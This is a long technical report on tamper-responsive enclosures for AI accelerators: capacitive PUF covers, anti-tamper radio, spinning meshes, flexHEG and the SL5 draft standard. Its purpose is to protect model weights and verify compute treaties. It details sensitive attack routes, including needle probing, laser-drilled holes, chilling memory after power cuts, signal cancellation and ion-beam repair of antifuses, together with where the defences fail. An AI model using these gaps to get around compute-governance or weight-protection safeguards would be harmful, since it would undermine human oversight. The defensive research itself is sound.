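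A hole changes the values more than heat does. In the measurements that Garb and colleagues analysed, warming increased the standard deviation by about 207 points, and drilling increased it by 787. They used this difference to apply a wiretap code, a technique from the 1970s for sending a message that the intended receiver can read but an eavesdropper on a noisier line can't. Here the receiver's line is an intact cover with ordinary noise and drift, and the eavesdropper's line is a cover with a hole in it.

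Their code mixes the 128 symbols so that errors concentrate in some positions and almost disappear from others. A simulation of both lines then determines how to use each position:

- 26 positions are unreliable even with an intact cover, so the code sets them to zero.
- 22 positions are readable even after drilling, so the code fills them with random symbols that have nothing to do with the secret.
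- 80 positions are readable only with an intact cover, and these carry the secret.

The owner can read 102 positions of three bits each, or 306 bits in total. A thief with a drilled cover gets the 66 random bits, which are useless, and partial information about the other 240. Garb and colleagues calculated that about 100 bits of uncertainty would remain. At a trillion guesses per second, trying every possibility would take about 40 billion years.

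Greater reliability would reduce that margin. If the designers tolerated one error per hundred in each position, the code could use 121 positions and the thief would face 158 bits of uncertainty, but the device would often fail to recover its own key. With the stricter setting, the simulated device failed four times per million start-ups at 20 °C, or once per million with a more thorough decoder. Each failure counts as tampering and triggers erasure. In a fleet of 100,000 devices that restarted daily, four failures per million would wipe one device every two or three days, unless the devices could measure again before erasing anything.

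These results apply only between 5 and 35 °C, the range the code supports, and many surfaces in an AI server are hotter. CCC's *physical unclonable functions the future technology for physical security enclosures* (2019), a talk by a researcher who worked on such enclosures, also lists ageing as a problem that needs additional measures. Garb and colleagues left laser-drilled holes, which can be a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, to other defences such as a thicker casing and potting.

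A sudden power cut could also expose model weights. The cover's circuits lose the key, but chilled working memory could keep its contents while the sensors are off. A designer would probably need to add a capacitor or small battery with enough energy to overwrite that memory.

### Radio waves as a tamper sensor

The ATR developed by Staat and colleagues has two antennas inside a closed metal case. One transmits at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz, and the other measures how strongly each arrives. The waves bounce off boards, cables and walls, so the pattern of strong and weak frequencies depends on what is in the case. A metal needle changes the pattern by adding another reflection. The monitor compares each measurement with a reference taken in a trusted place and raises an alarm when the average difference exceeds a threshold.

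In tests of the ATR, a robot pushed medical needles through ready-made holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the ATR reliably detected a 0.1 mm needle once it was 16 mm deep. The next test ran for ten days on a working Dell server with eight processor cores, whose load alternated between idle and full in a cycle of about three hours. The robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm.

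Fans and heat clearly affected the measurements. The signal jumped when the power supply's fans started and again when the main fans did, and over the ten days it rose and fell with the processors' load. Before the test, Staat and colleagues recorded 300 measurements under random load and excluded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarm, the ATR detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes. When radio chips costing less than $5 each replaced the laboratory instrument, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 holes.

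The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of reliability, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same ten days of data. A hotter week or a worn fan could push readings past it. The 117 holes were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. About 50 other usable holes were mostly in a region where the ATR barely detected the needle, and protecting that region would take more antennas. The ATR is also less sensitive close to the walls, so the underside of a motherboard near the bottom of the case might be open to attack.

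The prototype is also slow compared with a mesh. One measurement takes a quarter of a second and the monitor averages ten, so an attacker might have more than two seconds with a needle in place before the alarm. The researchers expect further engineering could shorten this delay. The ATR also needs backup power because it must treat any interruption as possible tampering.

### Fans, a narrower band and a cancelling signal

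Transmitting across 7 gigahertz of spectrum may break radio regulations. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested much narrower bands in a desktop computer by inserting a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. The full band detected every insertion, but a 20 megahertz band, the width of a basic Wi-Fi channel, missed 77% of them at one of the better frequencies.

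They then added a panel with 64 small reflectors. Software can switch each reflector individually to change how the waves travel through the case, and it searched for the setting in which a running fan disturbed the signal least. The table gives the results for a narrow band.

| Condition | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random panel settings, fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random settings, fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
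| Random settings, fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned panel, fan on, same threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned panel, fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 23% |

A single fan made the untuned system useless. Tuning helped a great deal, but a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per measurement is still far too high for a device that erases its keys. If it measured once a second, it would erase them after about 40 seconds on average. The configuration in the last row avoids this problem but misses nearly a quarter of the needles.

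The panel also helps against an attack that the first ATR study set aside. An attacker could build a copy of the server, measure how a needle changes the signal in the copy, and then transmit a second signal at the real server to cancel that change. This often worked in a simulation. When the software kept the panel's setting secret, the attacker's success rate fell below 10% at the best frequencies.

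Staat and colleagues suggested that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire would put less metal in the path of the radio waves, but nobody has yet reported testing the ATR against one. Staat and colleagues' tests also didn't cover the temperatures, humidity and shocks of shipping.

### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, based their inertial HSM on the observation that even a coarse mesh is difficult to attack while it is moving quickly. The mesh, made from ordinary circuit boards, spins around a stationary computer. It can consist of strips with gaps between them because it only has to sweep past every point once per turn.

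An attacker could try to stop the rotor first. An accelerometer on the rotor guards against this by measuring the centrifugal acceleration, *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the speed of rotation in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 centimetres from the axis, the acceleration is about 1,100 metres per second squared, or 110 times gravity. Halving the speed cuts it to a quarter, a change that even a cheap sensor would detect.

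Alternatively, the attacker could spin along with the mesh. People can tolerate only about 20 times gravity for a few seconds, so this would take a robot. To stay over the same 5 mm patch for ten seconds, the robot would have to match the rotor's speed to within about 50 parts per million, and then do work as delicate as fine soldering under extreme acceleration. Götte and Scheuermann considered this infeasible. Their argument is persuasive, but they didn't test it by attacking the prototype.

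The prototype showed that the mechanics can work. A lamp shining on solar cells powered the rotor's electronics, and an infrared link carried its data. The rotor exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute, but the prototype vibrated, so the researchers had to clamp it to a workbench. Above 300 revolutions per minute, the accelerometer's calibrated readings were within 0.5% of the theoretical values.

The sensor measures about 100 times gravity in normal operation, while the 2011 Tohoku earthquake shook the ground at about 0.3 times gravity. This difference supports the argument that false alarms are unlikely if the alarm triggers at half speed. A more sensitive alarm could catch a brief or slight slowdown, but it would have less margin, and worn bearings might set it off.

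Supplying power is harder for a rotating enclosure than for a fixed mesh. The motor would draw an estimated 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would last ten hours, and a two-day delivery would need five to ten such batteries.

In return, air can blow through the gaps in the rotating enclosure onto an ordinary heat sink. Götte and Scheuermann estimated that a sealed mesh in epoxy would limit a processor to about 30 watts, compared with a theoretical 600 watts for a conventional cooler. An authorised technician could also stop the rotor, replace a failed part and start it again, which is impossible with a mesh set in resin.

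The mesh is weakest at the shaft, where it moves slowly and has a hole in the middle. The prototype's shaft is a brass tube only 6 mm wide, which leaves little room for tools. A second spinning disc inside could further block access, but it would need its own monitoring circuit.

### Fitting a GPU tray with coolant pipes and network cables

Eight accelerators at 1,200 watts each give off 9.6 kilowatts of heat. If the cooling water warms by 10 °C, it has to flow at about 14 litres per minute, which requires an inlet and an outlet pipe, each with an inner diameter of roughly 12 mm. Dozens of network and power conductors also have to enter the enclosure.

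The inertial HSM is the worst fit for a single tray. To enclose a server 45 cm wide and 9 cm high, the rotor would have to be at least 46 cm across, about five times the server's height and too large for a standard rack. All the pipes and cables would have to pass through the shaft, making it several centimetres wide and much easier to attack. The cylindrical rotor is better suited to a stack of servers that fills it. HIIG, the Berlin institute where the researchers worked, advertises that inertial HSMs can protect a whole server, with about a hundred times the space and cooling capacity of a conventional HSM. That is a projection from the small prototype, and no larger one appears to be public.

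Capacitive covers, by contrast, are hard to scale up. Enclosing the same server would take about 46 covers the size of those Immler and colleagues made, with a seam around each and holes for the pipes. If the key depended on all of them, the rate of failed start-ups would rise from four per million to about one in 5,400, even at 20 °C. Larger covers would mean fewer seams, but a single manufacturing defect would spoil a larger piece.

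A cover is better suited to a small, cool module that holds the server's keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests PUF enclosures to protect AI hardware when it has no power, and recommends combining several tamper sensors that can trigger one another.

The ATR is the only one of the three that researchers have tested in a full-sized server, and pipes and cables are less of a problem for it than for the other two. Its waves are 3 to 14 cm long, so openings of a few millimetres hardly matter, and a metal pipe joined to the case acts as part of the wall. A tray with liquid cooling throughout may not need fans. However, water in plastic hoses absorbs radio waves by an amount that depends on its temperature, and GPUs' heat output varies far more than the Dell server's did.

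Many trays are also only 4.4 cm high. The insensitive zone extends about a quarter of a wavelength from each wall, or 0.8 to 3.5 cm, so it would take up much of the space inside. The 40 mm needle from the server test would reach almost from the lid to the floor. On this evidence, the ATR would very probably detect someone who opened a tray to fit an interposer under a memory module, but it might miss a short needle. It could be a good replacement for a lid switch if its false-alarm rate doesn't worsen over years of use, but it isn't yet a substitute for a Level 4 mesh.

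Fixed meshes are improving as well. Götte and Scheuermann (2026), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, send short electrical pulses along a mesh and record the echoes, which change if someone touches or solders a conductor. The circuit's parts cost less than €10, and in their tests it detected every instance of several kinds of attack, including probing and fine soldering. It works with meshes on ordinary circuit boards, so a manufacturer might be able to line a chassis with flat panels instead of wrapping it in delicate foil, although the seams, pipe openings and battery would still be problems.

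No sensor of this kind detects an attacker who stays outside the case. *Hacking the “unhackable” chips* (it4sec) describes a recent method in which the attacker transmits radio waves at a shielded device and studies the reflections, for instance through its power cable, for traces of what the processor is doing.

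## The flexHEG proposal: a tamper-responsive enclosure for AI accelerators

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposed security system for AI accelerators. An enclosure with tamper sensors would surround the accelerator, much as IBM's mesh surrounds its coprocessors, and a second processor inside would check how the owner uses the accelerator. The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a design, and ARIA commissioned a longer three-part study, published in April 2025.

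The main purpose of flexHEG is to verify or enforce rules on AI computing. Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each wants proof that the other is complying, but neither will let foreign inspectors study its training code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) suggests that hardware could take the place of a trusted inspector. The second processor, called the guarantee processor, would count its accelerator's operations, combine the count with those from other accelerators and sign a statement that the total stayed under the limit. The statement need not reveal anything else about the model. The guarantee processor could also block training runs that broke the rules, if configured to enforce them.

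In theory, software alone could prove such claims cryptographically, but IFP, a Washington think tank, believes those proofs currently require far too much computation for AI workloads.

The guarantee processor would offer little assurance without an enclosure, because someone could cut its connection to the accelerator, feed it false data or steal its signing key. The attacker may be the owner, unlike with an IBM 4770, where the bank that buys the module wants its mesh to work. A government that has secretly decided to break a treaty would want to defeat the enclosures in its own data centres, and it would have years to do so and thousands of identical units to practise on.

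How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. A thief who wants model weights may need to open only one device, while a government that wants to train a forbidden model may need to open thousands. An enclosure that takes a skilled team a month to defeat might therefore be strong enough to enforce a treaty but not to protect the weights.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers enclosures ranging in size from a single chip to a whole data centre. The table applies the paper's reasoning to four of these sizes.

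| Boundary | Attack surface | Repair | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Smallest, but all connections leaving the chip are exposed | Replace the accelerator, as now | Longest: the chip maker has to take part |
| Board | One accelerator, its memory and its power circuits are inside | Replace the board, as now | Shorter, but each board needs its own design |
| Tray | Several accelerators and their host processors are inside | One failure affects the whole sealed tray | Shorter still if the enclosure fits a standard tray |
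| Rack | Largest, and one breach exposes every accelerator | The rack needs spares for parts that fail | Probably shortest, since it depends least on the accelerator's design |

A chip-scale enclosure would force an attacker to use equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. The manufacturer could also add it before the chip passes to other companies. But Petrie and Aarne estimated that it might take one to four years to add integrated flexHEG hardware to all the leading accelerators. Using data from Epoch AI, a research institute, they expected the new chips to take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

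Larger enclosures need less help from the chip maker, but they are harder to repair. A technician who opens a sealed tray to replace one failed accelerator could also tamper with other parts inside. The operator could install spare accelerators and let the system work around failures, as solid-state drives do with worn-out memory cells. This would be easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where the chips form a grid and a failed chip disrupts the routes through it.

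*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats sealed servers and sealed chips as separate mechanisms. In the server version, the chips don't need to change because the enclosure provides the tamper protection and devices that sample the network traffic help detect rule-breaking.

FlexHEG might avoid the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, even though a board-sized enclosure leaves the host processor and its memory outside. In one version of the design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock, which can encrypt it. The owner of the weights could then send the decryption key to the guarantee processor instead of to a virtual machine on the host, so the host would handle only ciphertext. Petrie and Aarne thought a modified network card would be the most promising interlock for existing servers. But some data in such a server can still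 reach the accelerator by other routes, so the enclosure and the interlock would have to be designed together.

### Four ways to let the heat out

An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne described four ways to move it across.

The first is to put a thin barrier between the chip and its cold plate, the liquid-cooled metal block that sits on top. The barrier has to conduct heat extremely well, because the heat leaves through such a small area. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues calculated the effect of a copper wall 2 cm thick on a chip that gives off 700 watts through 820 square millimetres:

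ΔT = (700 / 0.00082) × 0.02 / 401 ≈ 42 °C

Here 401 is copper's thermal conductivity in watts per metre per degree. With the outside at 20 °C, the chip would be at 62 °C, which is acceptable. A thinner copper wall would keep it cooler, but a tamper mesh also needs insulation between its conductors. By the same formula, a plastic film 0.025 mm thick would add more than 100 °C, while half a millimetre of aluminium nitride, a ceramic that conducts heat well, would add about 2.5 °C. A barrier in this position would therefore probably need conductors embedded in ceramic, and the rest of the board would still need a separate cover.

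The second option is to run coolant pipes through the wall, which suits current liquid-cooled racks and leaves the chip's own cooling unchanged. However, the pipes create openings. An attacker who pushed a tool down a pipe would still have to cut through metal to reach the electronics, but the mesh on the outer wall might not detect that cut. Petrie and Aarne suggested placing a protective layer in the opening that lets liquid through, but it would slow the flow and could clog.

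In the third, the coolant circulates in a sealed loop inside the enclosure and passes its heat to the building's water in an exchanger at the boundary. The exchanger can spread the heat over a much larger area than the chip does. If its plates had a total area of half a square metre, 0.2 mm of plastic mesh across them would add only about 2.4 °C at 1,200 watts. However, the pump is also inside the sealed enclosure, where nobody can replace it.

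Air-cooled accelerators would need the fourth option, a wall of metallized foam. Air can pass through the foam's winding pores, but a probe has no straight path through them. A radio sensor inside would measure the foam's particular shape and detect changes to it. A 1,200-watt accelerator needs about 50 litres of air per second if the air warms by 20 °C, so the fans would have to be powerful. This is a problem for a radio sensor because a single ordinary fan caused many false alarms in the tests by Shaygan Tabar and colleagues.

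### Erasing secrets or disabling the accelerator

In the 2024 design, a break-in would erase the secrets and permanently disable the accelerator. The 2025 version makes disabling the accelerator optional, because the two responses protect against different things.

If the enclosure destroys the keys and weights before a thief who cuts it open can read them, the thief gets only the hardware. But the accelerator still works, so a government that wanted to escape a treaty could accept the loss of the keys, disconnect the guarantee processor and train whatever it liked. To prevent this, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can remove the guarantee processor.

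Petrie and Aarne listed three ways to disable the chip in response to tampering. In one, large capacitors could charge during normal operation and apply a destructive voltage to critical parts of the chip when the sensors detected an intrusion. This requires no change to the chip, so it might work on existing accelerators.

Antifuses would have to be part of the chip's design. An antifuse is a tiny component that starts as a gap in a circuit and becomes a permanent connection when it receives a high voltage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them among the multiplication circuits and design each circuit to stop working once its antifuse is set. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues left open whether an automated focused ion beam could repair antifuses quickly enough for the repair to be worthwhile to an attacker.

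The third method uses nanothermite, a reactive material that burns intensely when ignited by a small electrical pulse. The manufacturer could add it during packaging without redesigning the chip, but this would complicate production, and a bad design might be dangerous.

The 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* describes a cruder method, destroying the chip with explosives. This worked in four of eight tests on an NVIDIA P100, an older data-centre GPU. The talk's abstract calls the approach suitable for immediate deployment, which is hard to reconcile with that result or with the permits and containment it would need. The tests also didn't include a tamper sensor or an enclosure.

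A less destructive approach is to encrypt the accelerator's firmware with a key that the device derives from the enclosure, as with the capacitive cover. Breaking the enclosure would destroy the key, so the accelerator couldn't start. But the firmware is the same on every unit, so an attacker would need only one unencrypted copy to get all the disabled units working again. Petrie and Aarne pointed out that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

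An enclosure that both erased the weights and destroyed the GPU die would need to erase the weights first. Destroying the die would also destroy the circuits that can overwrite the HBM, and the HBM's memory cells might keep the weights for a little longer.

Disablement also makes false alarms more expensive. If a false alarm only erased secrets, the operator could load the weights again, provided the device had a secure way to receive new keys, but if it disabled the accelerator, they would have to buy another. The mechanism could also attract saboteurs, so Petrie and colleagues kept the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor to prevent anyone from triggering it remotely.

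### Zeroizing 80 gigabytes

The erasing circuit in an IBM card has to clear only a small amount of memory. An accelerator holds the model weights in its working memory, the HBM, and NVIDIA documents no encryption for the HBM on its current data-centre GPUs, so the enclosure would have to clear all of the HBM.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a memory bandwidth of about 3.35 terabytes per second. Overwriting everything once would take at least 24 milliseconds:

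80 GB / 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.024 s

An attacker may cut the power first, so the enclosure has to store enough energy to complete its tamper response. If the GPU drew its full 700 watts throughout, it would need about 17 joules, which a 20-millifarad capacitor could supply while discharging from 48 to 24 volts. A Blackwell GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory would need about 43 joules at 1,200 watts. Capacitors for either amount would fit in a server, although they would take up space on a crowded board.

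Making sure that the overwriting happens is harder. IBM's tamper controller can erase its memory without help from the card's software, but an outside circuit can't write directly to HBM because only the GPU die has the necessary connections. NVIDIA's GPUs already overwrite their memory when an administrator changes the confidential computing mode, but firmware controls that process, and an attacker might crash the firmware before opening the enclosure. A reliable version would need a separate erasing circuit on the die, which only the chip maker could add.

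A company retrofitting an enclosure to existing GPUs could fall back on a weaker defense, cutting the power and letting the data in memory fade. HBM runs hot, so the data should usually fade quickly. To recover it, an attacker would have to chill the stacks in place and find a way to read them before the charge leaked away. That would be difficult, but the enclosure would be relying on this difficulty instead of erasing the data itself.

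If the GPU encrypted everything it wrote to HBM, the enclosure would only have to destroy one key, as IBM's cards and the ENFORCER do. The GPU's caches would still contain some plaintext, but they hold only tens of megabytes, and a circuit on the die could clear them in a tiny fraction of a second.

### The cost of encrypting the memory traffic

Petrie and Aarne estimated how much work this encryption would involve on an H100. They assumed it would use AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and detects changes to it.

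1. AES with a 256-bit key processes data in 14 rounds. At about four operations per byte in each round, that makes roughly 50 operations per byte.
2. The check for changes adds about half as much again, for a total of 75.
3. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second.
4. HBM carries about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so encrypting all of it would take 3 × 10¹² × 75 = 2.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 11% of the total.

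The same calculation gives much smaller shares for the slower connections:

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Share of the H100's operations |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the HBM bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second, which would give 11% again. Their stated result of 0.5% matches the PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second that they list elsewhere.

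These are order-of-magnitude figures. An earlier NVLink estimate, in the 2024 report, used 60 operations per byte for AES alone and credited the number to Wikipedia and the AI model Claude. The comparison also treats all operations as interchangeable, but most of an H100's 8-bit operations are multiplications and additions in matrix circuits, which are badly suited to AES. Encrypting HBM traffic in software could therefore take far more than 11% of the GPU's time.

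Dedicated circuits would take far less. A pipelined AES circuit works on many blocks at once and can finish a 16-byte block in every clock cycle. At 1.5 gigahertz, each circuit encrypts 24 gigabytes per second, so 125 of them could handle the full 3,000 gigabytes per second. If each had a million transistors, the 125 would total about 0.16% of the H100's 80 billion. They would use some power and might add a little delay, but they would leave the GPU's computing circuits free. This matters because an 11% loss would be well above the 1–2% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne considered tolerable in typical cases.

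Encryption used only for zeroization could also be simpler. Omitting the check for changes lowers the estimate from 11% to about 7.6%. The ciphertext would not need to vary with every write either. The TEE.fail attack depended on watching the memory over time, but a thief who opened an enclosure after it had destroyed the key would have only a single snapshot, in which repeated ciphertext reveals almost nothing. A probe that got past the sensors undetected could still watch the memory over time.

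### Whether an enclosure can stop a state

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best secure enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne concluded that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", though they could not estimate the cost per device.

They mentioned the software attack on the IBM 4758 but didn't cite a successful physical one. Still, the judgement is plausible. A state could buy many identical enclosures, destroy most of them while learning how they work, and keep its attack method secret. If it took part in designing the enclosure, as a party to a treaty might, it could also plant a weakness, such as a material that a particular laser can penetrate.

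Longview Philanthropy, which funds work in this area, reached a similar view. It distinguishes covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect not to be caught, from overt ones, who don't care whether they are caught. It expects that overt adversaries would probably succeed in tampering, but that a good enclosure combined with inspections and cameras could deter covert ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. It puts companies that want to avoid licensing costs in the lowest of its three tiers of attackers, and considers existing defences such as signed firmware adequate against them in principle.

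Deterrence works less well for protecting model weights, because a spy needs to open only one machine and would already have copied the weights by the time an inspector found the hole.

### Embedded off-switches

If a state can get through the enclosure, a designer might instead spread the protection throughout the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block would control a minor but essential function, such as part of the addition circuitry or a switch that routes data, and would disable that function without a valid licence.

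A block starts with no allowance when the chip powers on. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use, perhaps a regulator, who signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which every operation uses up. An old licence won't work again because the block generates a new number for each one. A thief can't avoid the check by disconnecting the chip from the internet, because the block stops when its allowance runs out.

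Petrie argues that the number of blocks makes this design hard to defeat. An attacker usually has to succeed only once, but here would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them. A voltage glitch that fooled one block would probably leave thousands of others working. Editing the blocks with an ion beam would take thousands of precise cuts per chip, and the most common ion-beam tools cannot resolve features as small as those on modern chips. The blocks store only a public key, so they contain no secret to extract.

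The signature-checking circuits would take up little space. A compact one has about 9,000 logic gates, or up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would therefore need up to 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the number on an H100.

However, the off-switch prevents only unauthorised use. It has no sensor and erases nothing. If someone attached a probe to a licensed accelerator while it was running, the blocks would keep working and the weights would still leak. The off-switch could replace the part of flexHEG's tamper response that disables the accelerator, but not the part that protects data.

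The design also depends on chip makers, who would need years to develop and produce new accelerators. A flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Operators of data centres with no outside connection might object to sending out the random numbers, because an insider could try to hide stolen data among them. For 10,000 blocks, these numbers come to 160 kilobytes per request. Petrie presented calculations and a design but no test chip, and listed conventional secure enclosures among the additional defences against physical tampering.

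### Funding and prototypes up to late 2026

By August 2024, work was under way on a demonstrator made from off-the-shelf parts and costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues described it as a starting point that would not meet all the security requirements, and they reported no tests of an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne later mentioned a prototype that tests the monitoring half of flexHEG by measuring an accelerator's power consumption to learn what kind of work it is doing.

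Petrie and Aarne outlined a $10 million to $100 million programme for a complete system. The enclosure in that plan is only tamper-evident. They estimated that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take two to ten person-years, and wanted results within one to three years. They gave tamper resistance lower priority, partly because they expected companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. NVIDIA has not yet documented any such product. Petrie and colleagues noted that no existing standard covers tamper protection suited to AI chips, which leaves buyers without a specification to ask for.

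Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for research on hardware mechanisms of this kind, apparently in 2025. Its call for proposals included tamper-responsive enclosures that fit existing NVIDIA GPUs, and attempts to break them. Longview also considered giving a similar amount to start a dedicated organisation that would produce working flexHEG devices within two to three years.

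At least one company, TamperSec, is working on the enclosure. In a hiring post, jonathan h wrote that it is developing secure enclosures for AI hardware that prevent even nanometre-scale changes to the chips. But the post sought an engineer to design and prototype hardware, and it included no test results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists TamperSec as earlier work on chips that stop functioning when someone breaks their enclosure. It rates the feasibility of such chips as medium and estimates that they will take one to five years.

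None of these accounts reports a laboratory test of a working tamper-responsive enclosure around a data-centre accelerator, though one may exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among the proposed ways to verify AI agreements, citing 2026 work by Happel.

Cankaya and colleagues themselves proposed leaving the accelerators unmodified and using a device to record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An inspector could later check the fingerprint against the work the operator declared. They expected a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. This approach avoids the problems of cooling and repairing sealed hardware, but it would not stop a technician from probing a server and carrying the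 recording out of the building. It therefore depends on someone else physically monitoring the site.

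## The SL5 draft standard: tamper protection for accelerators inside a guarded building

An AI company that controls its data centre can post guards and lock the doors, which can provide some of the protection of a sealed enclosure. Security Level 5 (SL5) combines these measures with tamper protection on the accelerators. It is the highest of the five levels in RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. The levels rate a whole company by the kind of attacker it could keep away from its weights, whether the attacker comes through the network, the supply chain or physical entry to the building. They are separate from the FIPS levels, which end at 4 and rate a single module.

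Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of requirements for the level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. They assume the attacker is a state operation equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

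According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, US AI companies should be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years, so the draft standard deals with those first and aims for 2028 or 2029. Its strictest hardware rules apply to "Weight Enclaves", the isolated parts of a company's network where machines work directly with the most sensitive models.

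### Control SR-9

The draft takes its controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures, and adds guidance for AI companies. Control SR-9 calls for a tamper protection programme. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to every accelerator in a Weight Enclave, and they don't consider protecting only the root of trust to be enough. Because an accelerator computes with decrypted data, tamper protection must also cover the compute cores and "all contexts where confidential data exists in plaintext".

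On an H100, that would include the HBM as well as the memory on the die. It might not include the host's memory, because other controls in the draft require data to reach the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator then blocks the host's access to its memory, decrypts the data, and encrypts any results before the host can read them. Accelerators must also encrypt the links between them and prove their identity without relying on the host. An attacker who stole the host processor's attestation key, as in TEE.fail, should therefore gain much less from it. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell GPUs don't yet meet this requirement, since their memory isolation and code checks depend on the host's TEE.

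SR-9 is much less specific about how to protect the plaintext. Each company chooses mechanisms based on its own threat model and risk assessment. Under the guidance, the mechanisms should detect tampering, but the response only "may include zeroization". A mesh that wiped the HBM within milliseconds would satisfy this, and arguably a hard coating with a sensor that alerted a guard would too.

The draft is stricter about network encryptors, the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. They need FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or above, and each connection must have two in series from different suppliers. An independent laboratory therefore has to test the encryptors, which protect the weights in transit. The draft requires no FIPS level, sensor or laboratory test for accelerators, even though they hold the weights in plaintext. Adding a FIPS level for accelerators would not be enough,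 because the FIPS erasure tests cover keys and not weights.

The draft standard requires companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They don't cover tamper protection, although a buyer of several thousand accelerators could afford to destroy a few in testing. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, for example by X-ray, before first use and periodically afterwards. An X-ray might reveal an added component, but it wouldn't show whether a tamper sensor would trigger an erasure.

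A stricter SR-9 could require the accelerator to overwrite all its HBM within, say, 100 milliseconds of a breach, even if the attacker had cut the power and crashed the firmware. A laboratory could test this on samples. An H100 needs 24 milliseconds to overwrite its HBM at full memory speed, so a 100-millisecond limit would leave some margin.

The vagueness may be deliberate, because no accelerator maker has documented tamper response of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. They advise companies to write tamper protection into purchase contracts while the chip maker is still designing the chip, since it can't add these features after the design goes to the factory. But SR-9 as written gives a chip maker little design guidance, and a buyer would struggle to prove that a delivered chip fell short.

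### A room as a large enclosure

The building requirements are far more concrete. Thiergart and colleagues base them on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for rooms that hold its most closely guarded information. All SL5 equipment must be in a "Red Zone" that meets the relevant parts of the directive. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and the openings for power and cooling must not weaken it. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone following an authorised person in.

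A Red Zone works on the same principle as a tamper-responsive module, with a barrier, sensors and a response.

| | IBM 4770 | SL5 Red Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Mesh around the electronics | Walls, floor and ceiling |
| Sensors | Mesh, temperature, voltage | Sensors at entry points, motion detectors inside |
| Response | Erases its main keys in under a millisecond | Guards respond within 5 or 15 minutes |
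| After a false alarm | The card is permanently unusable | The guards return to their posts |
| Repairs | None | Cleared or escorted staff |

The 15-minute limit applies when staff lock sensitive material in approved containers before leaving. A running server holds weights in memory day and night, so the five-minute limit for openly stored material would presumably apply. Five minutes is 300,000 times as long as a millisecond.

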